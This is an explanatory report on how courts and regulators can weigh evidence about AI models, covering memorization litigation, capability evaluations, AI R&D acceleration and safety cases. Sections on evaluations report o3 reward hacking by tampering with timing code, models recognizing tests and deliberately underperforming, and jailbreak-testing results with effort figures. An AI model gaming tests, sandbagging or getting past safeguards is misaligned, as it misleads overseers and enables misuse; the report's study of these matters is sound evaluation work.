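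In December Wang declined to reconsider her order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not shown how the disclosure endangered its users, given that it had removed identifying details and a court order restricted who could see the data. On January 5, 2026, Sidney Stein, the judge in charge of the litigation, upheld her order. He reasoned that users had voluntarily shared their conversations with OpenAI, which gave them a weaker privacy interest than people whose phones the government had tapped.

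OpenAI's concern deserves some weight, because removing names does not always hide who wrote a conversation about an illness or a divorce. Searching the logs itself and handing over only the matches would have exposed far fewer people, but OpenAI's opponents could not have checked whether the search missed anything. The denominator of OpenAI's own 0.00012% figure includes the conversations without copied text, so they are relevant to the case even if no lawyer reads them. An expert can search them by computer in a secure setting, which protects users better than giving copies to every law firm.

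### Missing and replaced conversations

A count from the logs is only as reliable as the sample it is drawn from. In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI spoiled the sample in several ways. This is one side's account, and they redacted parts of it in the public version.

The publishers say the first delivery, in December 2025, contained 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say this version still hid many mentions of their names and websites, which made searching harder.

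They also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the first lawsuit, including some after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve its logs. By the time the company assembled the sample, more than a million of the chosen conversations no longer existed, and it replaced them. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say it replaced over two million in total, or 10% of the sample, but the two figures they itemize add up to about 9%.

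Replacing 10% of the sample could not by itself turn a rare event into a common one. If the missing two million conversations had contained copies at ten times the rate of the other 18 million, a complete sample would have contained about 46 copies instead of 24, or one in every 440,000 conversations. The publishers' expert also concluded that the replacements left too few conversations that used web search. That could weaken the publishers' separate claim about ChatGPT's browsing, but it has little bearing on memorization.

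The deletions before sampling are more worrying, because there were so many and users chose some of them. Someone who uses ChatGPT to get around a paywall may be more likely to delete the conversation, or to use temporary chats, which OpenAI does not keep. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York took a sensible step toward testing this in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*. It ordered two random samples of recent logs so that the parties could compare the "hit rate" in conversations marked for deletion with the rate in the rest. If the publishers' text had turned up equally often in both, the deletions would probably not have biased the count much. The result is withheld from the publishers' public filing.

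Of the 108 million logs, 88 million date from before OpenAI installed its filter, and the other 20 million are the disputed sample. Even if all 68 alleged copies came from the older logs, the rate there would be about 0.8 per million, lower than the 1.2 per million in the disputed sample. This supports OpenAI's claim that copying was rare, but only weakly, because the experts may have used different search methods and OpenAI also selected and stored the older logs.

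OpenAI objected to the preservation order from the start because it required the company to keep conversations that users had asked it to delete. The two sides agreed in October 2025 to end that duty, in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

### The sanctions the publishers want

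The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose. They also want it to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, to tell the jury so, and to forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise. They seek their legal and expert costs as well. They accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the court that it could not search its own data. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that a lawyer for the Daily News said the company should be punished for "hiding and destroying evidence".

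OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (MLex, 2026) reports that the company called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued the publishers had mischaracterized events and were attacking practices that are routine in large lawsuits.

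If a judge finds that a party lost electronic evidence, the federal rules allow the judge to order measures to cure the harm. The judge may presume that the evidence was unfavorable to that party only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. The judge has wider powers against a party that disobeyed an order, including treating a disputed fact as proven. The publishers invoke both rules.

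Barring OpenAI from using the sample would fit the alleged misconduct, because a party that damaged a sample should not benefit from the resulting estimate. A finding of "substantial and systematic" copying would go much further, because it would replace a flawed measurement with a conclusion that, according to OpenAI, no expert's search of the logs supports. If the court found that OpenAI acted deliberately, it could justify such a finding as a punishment or a deterrent, but it should not treat the finding as an estimate of what the missing logs contained.

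Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March, Bloomberg Law reported. In September, the publishers held back their claims against OpenAI about copied output until the court decides the new motion, according to PPC Land. OpenAI relied on the 24 copies again in an October 23 brief, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). As of November 2, the court had not yet decided whether the case can end without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

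### An expert who relied on another model

Simple software can count verbatim copies, and another expert can repeat the count exactly. Looser similarity is harder to measure, and experts may use LLM-as-judge scoring for it. One side has challenged an expert who used this method in the Mosaic litigation in San Francisco, where authors are suing the AI company MosaicML and its owner, Databricks, over the use of pirated books for training. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), which supports the companies, lists an October 30, 2026, hearing on their request for judgment without a trial.

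The argument for using a model to score outputs for copying is that no team of people can read a million outputs, and human reviewers disagree and get tired. The objection is that an expert who can't explain why the model marked a passage as copied can't defend that mark under questioning. The model may also count shared facts, plots or genre conventions as similarities, although copyright does not protect them.

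An expert can partly answer this by having people check a random selection of the marks and then correcting the total for the errors they find. If the scoring model marks a share m of all outputs as copies, wrongly marks a share f of the innocent ones and catches a share s of the real copies, the estimated true share is:

(m − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a detection model flags 5% of outputs as copied, has a false-positive rate of 3%, and catches 80% of real copies. The corrected estimate of the copying rate is then (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 2.6%, about half the 5% flagged. If the false-positive rate were 4%, the estimate would fall to 1.3%. Checking 1,000 uncopied outputs by hand would not reliably distinguish 3% from 4%, so an expert estimating a rare event this way needs a much larger check. A judge could exclude an uncorrected estimate and still let the expert present individual passages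 that people have read and compared.

### Kadrey v. Meta

In June 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Meta against 13 authors whose books it had used to train its Llama models. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make the models reproduce the books and never obtained more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any book. The authors' expert did not show that Llama could reproduce a significant part of a book. Chhabria therefore concluded that Llama could not substitute for reading the books. He stressed that his decision did not establish that Meta's training was lawful in general, because the authors had made the wrong arguments and had not built a record to support better ones.

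Later research only partly agrees with this evidence. Cooper and colleagues' matched comparison found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the 13 authors who sued. Much of that book first appeared as magazine essays, so parts of it may have appeared many times in the training data. But Lemley and Cooper could not extract *Sandman Slim*, a novel by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey.

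Chhabria's finding may still have been right for the question before him, which was what readers could get from Llama. But a judge who had to decide whether Llama's weights contained Coates's book could not have relied on a test of the model's output alone. Because Meta publishes Llama's weights, researchers could return to that question after the ruling. They cannot do that with OpenAI's models in the New York case unless the company or a court lets them.

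### GEMA v. OpenAI

In November 2025 a Munich court decided that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters, had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics in simple prompts, with web search turned off, and received them largely intact. OpenAI argued that its models store no specific training text and that users are responsible for what they ask ChatGPT to write.

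The court found memorization by comparing the lyrics in the training data with the model's answers. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. It held that a work encoded in a model's weights counts as a copy if someone can make it perceptible by technical means. It also held that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for the answers because the requests were so simple.

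The facts were much easier to establish here than in the New York case, because the parties agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics and nobody had to estimate how often users asked for them. A model is unlikely to produce a whole existing song by chance, so the court did not need a false-positive rate. If the outputs had contained only a line or two of a song, it would have needed better evidence, such as a matched comparison. The case also involved only nine famous songs, whose lyrics appear on many websites, so it is weak evidence about whether the model has memorized obscure ones.

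### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the Munich decision, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result about an image generator. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI for training Stable Diffusion on its pictures. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not prove the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim about the images users generated, after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. The judge, Joanna Smith, still had to decide whether the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into Britain.

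She held that the model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store Getty's pictures and never had. Getty had argued that copying during training was enough to make the finished model infringing, not that the weights stored its pictures. The judge therefore never had to weigh competing evidence about memorization, and her decision does not establish that image models cannot memorize. In 2023, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion, using captions of heavily duplicated training pictures, and found 109 near-copies. The London and Munich courts also differed on the law, but much of the contrast between their rulings comes from what the parties chose to prove. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

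Getty partly won on trademarks because some early versions of Stable Diffusion produced images with distorted Getty watermarks. The judge wanted evidence of what happened in ordinary use, and she examined each version of the model separately. The claim failed for the later versions because Getty had no evidence that any user in Britain had generated a watermark with them.

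## Testing claims about what a model can do

In a copyright case, a judge can compare a model's output with the original article. There is no equivalent of the original article for checking a claim that a model can break into a bank's computers or cannot help an amateur grow a virus. Evidence for these claims comes from capability evaluations, in which testers give a model tasks and infer its ability from the results.

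### How an evaluation works

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The testers first choose tasks that represent that ability, such as attacking 200 programs with known flaws. They write the prompt, decide whether the model may run commands or search the web, and limit how much text it may generate per attempt. They run each task once or several times, then score the results using an answer key, an automatic check of whether the attack worked, human experts, or a language model acting as a judge. Researchers call a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method a benchmark.

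A score of 58% means little by itself, so testers often compare models with people. xAI (2025) reported in its model card for Grok 4 that the model's biology abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines", while its ability to carry out a complete cyberattack remained below a professional's. Both comparisons depend on who the people were, how long they had and which tools they could use. For example, a model can more easily outscore biologists if they are answering from memory and outside their specialty.

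METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures the difficulty of its tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. It then reports a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked these figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could move any one model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of six hours might really be anywhere from 2.6 to 14 hours. An expert can therefore testify with much more confidence about the trend than about a single model's horizon.

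### Where scores mislead

A model may have seen the test questions during training and recall the answers. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one of OpenAI's two reasons for abandoning a popular benchmark of real software bugs. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the official fixes or task descriptions from memory. The other reason was faulty scoring. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious defects in 59.4% of them, including automatic tests that rejected working fixes. That is 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a perfect programmer might have scored only about 84%. Recall raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two errors may not cancel out.

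A model can also earn points without doing the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR found that o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that timed its work. A tester who looked only at the scores would have wrongly concluded that o3 had written some very fast programs.

Even a correctly scored benchmark may measure the wrong thing. A multiple-choice virology exam tests knowledge, but growing a virus also takes practical skill. A model could do well on the exam and still be unable to guide a beginner through a failed experiment. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that many relied on vague or contested definitions of the ability they were supposed to measure. If a developer inferred an ability from such a benchmark, a judge would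 recognize the same kind of gap between data and opinion that led to the exclusion of the experts' testimony in *Joiner*.

Test results also depend on which version of the model the testers used. xAI (2025) ran all the evaluations in its report on Grok 4 Fast on a "near-final release checkpoint", meaning a copy of the weights saved shortly before the developer finished the model. The difference between the checkpoint and the finished model may have been trivial, but readers cannot tell. Safeguards cause a larger problem. If a model refuses to answer 40 of 100 questions about pathogens and the testers score the refusals as failures, the result understates what the model knows. Someone who gets past the safeguards, or removes them after downloading the weights, will have the model's full ability.

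### What 62% and 58% can prove

Suppose model A answers 124 of 200 questions correctly, or 62%, and model B answers 116, or 58%. If the questions are a random sample of those the testers could have asked, the approximate 95% interval for a score p on n questions is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 62% ± 6.7 points for A, or about 55% to 69%, and 58% ± 6.8 points for B, or about 51% to 65%. If the two models answered separate sets of questions, the interval for the four-point gap runs from −5.6 to +13.6 points, so B could easily be the better model.

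Usually both models answer the same questions, and then the result depends on how often only one of them is right. If A alone was right on 24 questions and B alone on 16, the interval for the gap is about −2 to +10 points, which is still inconclusive. But if A alone was right on eight questions and B alone on none, the interval is about +1 to +7 points, and equally good models would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. A court can't tell these cases apart if the expert reports only the two percentages.

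A's developer may say that A scored higher on this test and would probably score between 55% and 69% on similar questions. It may say that A is more capable only if the question-by-question results support that. If 60% is the level at which a model becomes dangerous, B's score of 58% does not establish that B is below that level.

Repeating each question ten times reduces the effect of luck in the model's answers, but not of luck in the choice of questions. The intervals are also calculated as if the 200 questions were unrelated. When several questions concern the same passage, the uncertainty is larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on some popular benchmarks it was more than three times the usual estimate. Many benchmark authors ignore uncertainty entirely. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16% of the benchmarks included a statistical test for comparing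 models.

### "Can" and "cannot"

One success may be enough to prove that a model can do something. If a model breaks into a test computer and the record shows how, later failures do not disprove that it can. Luck is a poor explanation for a working attack, though it could easily explain a correct answer to a four-option question. The opposing party can still argue that a person gave the model hints, that the model found the solution online or that the task was easier than it looked.

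The number of attempts still matters because a model may be able to do a task without doing it reliably. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). That is worrying if an attacker can try 50 times unnoticed, but much less so if the first failure is detected.

However many times a model fails at a task, the failures don't prove that it cannot do the task, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools or further training. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), a paper from the nonprofit Palisade Research, reports that language models solved 95% of a set of high-school-level hacking challenges with simple prompts, common tools and repeated attempts. Earlier teams had published scores of 29% and 72%. Some of the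 gain came from newer models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of elicitation, but anyone who had treated 29% as the limit of what language models could do would soon have been proved wrong.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small and badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. Under the FTC's substantiation rule, evidence like METR's would help Anthropic only if the company already had it when making the claim.

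Models can also recognize when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave differently in it, but one that did could appear less capable than it is, and the developer might not know.

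In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and colleagues (2025), working with the UK AI Security Institute, tried to detect models that deliberately underperform. One team trained some models to hide abilities, and another tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably, and better prompts did not consistently recover the hidden abilities. Further training did recover them, even with a single correct example of the task, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it could lead to false accusations. Researchers had trained these models to hide their abilities, and a model that did so without being trained to might be harder or easier to detect. Developers now report on this possibility. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological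 and nuclear risks.

The two kinds of claim therefore call for different disclosures.

| | "The model can do this" | "The model cannot do this" |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model and tools used | The same, plus any differences from the released model and whether safeguards were off |
| Attempts | The total, including failures | The total, the time and computing power per attempt, and whether more effort was still raising the score |
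| Effort | Any hints or human help | The prompts, tools and further training tried, and the testers' skills |
| Result | A full record of the success | Scores with intervals, near misses, and the score that would have counted as success |
| Other explanations | Checks for leaked answers and cheating | Proof that the same procedure finds abilities known to exist, and checks for deliberate underperformance |

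A developer can give its best prompts for weapons questions to a court or regulator in confidence, since it could reasonably object that publishing them would be reckless. It could also reasonably object to a standard that lets critics always demand one more attempt. The testers should instead try at least as hard as a plausible misuser would, with some margin for better methods that appear later. The margin should be larger for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall it. If the testers do less, a judge could still let an expert say that "five specialists failed in 200 hours" while excluding the opinion that the model "cannot" do the task.

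### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

Most of these difficulties arise in a current dispute over how much AI speeds up AI development. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets an acceleration threshold with two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI development, and AI must be a plausible cause of the speedup.

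METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure this. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff examined internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not test those models themselves. Their main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Such an index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, because a model can help with research long before the public sees it.

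Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

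The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The index has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain near the top may not represent the same improvement as one lower down. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

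Most but not all of the team shared the overall judgment, which also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Outsiders can therefore examine the 1.9 figure but not all of METR's reasons for believing it.

In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) found that the public data also fit well with a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Based on the public models alone, one could argue for a jump with no lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and notes that the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

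### Whether AI caused the speedup

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026. It calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them at scale to reason through problems step by step. AI agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's models show a similar break about a year later, so perhaps Anthropic simply adopted the same training method later. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, also found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because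 of reasoning models. This explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration well. It is less clear why the effect lasted a year, but OpenAI's apparently lasted too, and METR's main reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are redacted.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Neither figure contradicts a doubling of overall progress, because the first measures code output and the second measures how much faster staff think they work.

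Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, has estimated how they might fit together. Models improve through bigger training runs and better methods. If the two contributed equally before and training runs keep growing at the old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments, and in the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally:

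rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

Tripling that rate without extra computing power takes nine times the labor. Cotra estimates four to nine times, or perhaps ten once the easiest ideas have run out, which is close to the 12 in the staff polls.

The match is suggestive, but people judge their own speed badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, with an interval of 2% to 39%, yet believed afterward that the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) thinks programmers probably benefit more now, but its newer data are weak, partly because lower pay changed who took part. The amount of code produced can also mislead, because AI may write wordier code or a lot of code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing (METR 2026).

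### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

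Anthropic could defend the public wording, since 1.97 is less than two and the company had reasons to think the true figure was lower. But the claim had the same weakness as saying that model B, at 58%, is below a threshold of 60%. To support "not yet", Anthropic needed an upper limit below two, and it conceded in its private wording that it did not have one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

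### Google DeepMind's steady line

In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at its Google DeepMind laboratory, although AI was automating some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The article also reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

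This finding is compatible with METR's assessment of Anthropic. The two companies have different models, staff and indexes, so one could have sped up while the other did not. The findings would conflict only if someone used either one to describe the whole industry. The share of code changes that need human help is also a poor measure of speed, because it counts a change as needing help even if a person spent only five minutes correcting work that once took a day.

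Google's finding is still a negative claim that the company made about itself, and it needs the support such claims require. "Significant" could mean that Google would have noticed a 10% acceleration, or only a doubling. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so an index with similar uncertainty could look steady while progress ran at 1.4 times its old rate. The index could also stay steady despite a large contribution from AI if progress would otherwise have slowed as good ideas became harder to find. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Before relying on the October finding, a regulator should ask Google for the smallest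 acceleration its method could have detected and for the dates and scores of its unreleased models.

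## Testing claims that a model is safe

No single observation can prove that a model is safe, although a long verbatim passage can prove that it memorized a text, and one working attack can prove that it can break into a computer. A safety claim covers failures that may be very rare, uses that nobody has tried, and people who will look for whatever the testers missed. The worst outcomes have never happened, so nobody can measure how often they occur.

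### What "safe" has to specify

A statement like Anthropic's "safe for general use" is too vague to test. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) argues that readers should be able to identify a claim's subject, scope, threat, threshold and evidence, and the decision that depends on it. A judge or regulator can get most of this information by asking five questions.

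| Question | Untestable answer | Testable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | "Misuse" | Helping someone make a known biological weapon |
| Which users? | "Bad actors" | People with no relevant training and less than $30,000 |
| Which safeguards? | "Strong protections" | A named version of the model, with the filters and account bans in force on a given date |
| Which threshold? | "Low risk" | No more than a stated amount of expected harm per year |
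| For how long? | No answer | Until the model or a filter changes, and for six months at most |

Readers of test results can easily overlook whether the model's safeguards were on. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports tests it ran with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The results help show what the models can do, but they are not evidence of how well the public product's safeguards work. The time limit matters because developers keep changing their products. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want its findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

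### A safety case, step by step

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British military standard and describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is too weak to help an attacker. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could help and argues that safeguards prevent it. Developers are losing the option of making an inability case. OpenAI's system card rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), so the company's claims that the model is safe in those areas have to rest on safeguards.

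In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a control case for an imaginary developer. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a set threshold. They consider attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

The developer first hires a red team, people paid to get past the safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many hours each tester needs to get useful answers to them. Bans would interrupt the test, so the developer does not ban the testers but adds the time that a ban would have cost them. It then estimates how much those hours would slow a real attacker down. In simplified form:

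added harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the assistant − chance without it)

Suppose 20 people a year each spend 12 weeks on an attack that would cause $10 billion in damage. Without the assistant, each has a 0.1% chance of success, so the expected damage is $200 million a year. An assistant without safeguards would raise the chance to 2% and the expected damage to $4 billion. If getting past the safeguards takes eight of the 12 weeks, each attacker has only four weeks left to work on the attack, which might give a 0.3% chance. Expected damage is then $600 million, of which the assistant added $400 million. A developer whose threshold for added damage is $500 million could release the assistant with these safeguards.

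If the safeguards delay the attacker by only four weeks, the chance of success might be 1%. The assistant would then add $1.8 billion, more than three times the threshold.

| Step in the argument | Evidence the developer offers | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route | Experts' reading of capability tests | The tests missed another route, or skilled attackers benefit too |
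| The red team is at least as good as real attackers | Credentials, large rewards and equal resources | Thousands of users may find what a small team did not |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments that it has no reason or ability to pretend | Newer models often recognize tests |
| The estimates of attempts, damage and success are cautious (the weakest step) | Expert assessment | Other experts would choose different numbers |
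| The developer fixes new weaknesses within a month | Written policies and simulations | Some attacks take only days |

An opposing expert would do best to attack the fourth step. The developer can measure the red team's hours but needs judgment to convert them into a probability of catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues offer only "expert assessment" for this step, which a judge could exclude under *Joiner*. They also describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer could strengthen this step by disclosing each expert's estimates separately and showing which estimates would push the result over the threshold.

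The one-month deadline also depends on these estimates. In a simulation with example settings, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a technique that defeated all the safeguards appeared, so a developer that needed a month to respond could have done so in time. Clymer and colleagues accept that this approach would not work for an attack that someone could complete in a few days.

### What a clean test record proves

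Developers often support safety claims by reporting that a model did nothing wrong in a large number of tests. The 3/n limit that applied to OpenAI's 710 sampled articles applies to these records as well, and a short calculation explains it. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

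(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or a million failures in a billion uses. To support a claim of no more than one failure per billion uses, a developer would need three billion trials without a failure. The true rate may be far below these upper limits, or even zero, but the trials alone can't show that.

The limit also holds only if the scoring catches every failure. If an LLM judge detects only 80% of harmful answers, 3,000 apparently clean trials put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.125%.

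A more serious problem is that the formula applies only if the testers drew their trials at random from the uses they want to describe. Developers can do this for accidents in ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, by sampling real conversations. But attackers do not choose their prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a trillion gets past a model's safeguards. Random testing would almost certainly miss such a prompt, and ordinary users would hardly ever type one. An attacker who finds one can reuse it and post it online, and the safeguards' failure rate against attackers could then rise from almost zero to almost 100% without any change to the model.

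Testers therefore measure how much effort it takes to break the safeguards. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years of work for a single chip, on an automated search for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. This search is much better evidence than a few thousand random prompts, but no formula like 3/n converts it into a limit on what a different kind of search would find.

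OpenAI also argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards put barriers all along the chain. Suppose each of three barriers lets through 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three, but if the same attacks get past every barrier, 10% do. A developer that multiplies the rates should show that its testers tried to defeat all the barriers at once.

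### What outside testers found

A universal jailbreak is a technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute found one for every system it tested, and that some safeguards had become much harder to beat. The Decoder describes a later AISI test of GPT-5.5. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, ran the same automated attacks against four models and compared them in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

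| Tester | Model and type of misuse | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A leading system, biology | 10 minutes of expert work |
| UK AISI | Another leading system released six months later, biology | Over 7 hours of expert work |
| UK AISI, according to The Decoder | GPT-5.5, cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5, all types tested | $58 (cyberattacks alone, $24) |
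| FAR.AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with AISI's record of breaking every system it tested. FAR.AI's main figures assume a low-effort attacker using its toolkit, while AISI used specialists who could invent new techniques. For some models, FAR.AI found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks when it added expertise. It calls its ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The dollar figures estimate the cost of searching with FAR.AI's toolkit, so a regulator could use them to compare models but not to predict what a skilled attacker would spend.

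Courts and regulators should treat the roughly fortyfold difference between AISI's first two results with similar care, because each figure describes one team's search of one system, and a lucky guess could have shortened either search. Getting an answer is also different from causing harm, and AISI notes that its measure does not capture whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

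Protection against one kind of misuse is weak evidence of protection against another. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that it took five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A more capable model is also not automatically safer. AISI found that models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. It attributes most of the difference to how much work developers put into defenses.

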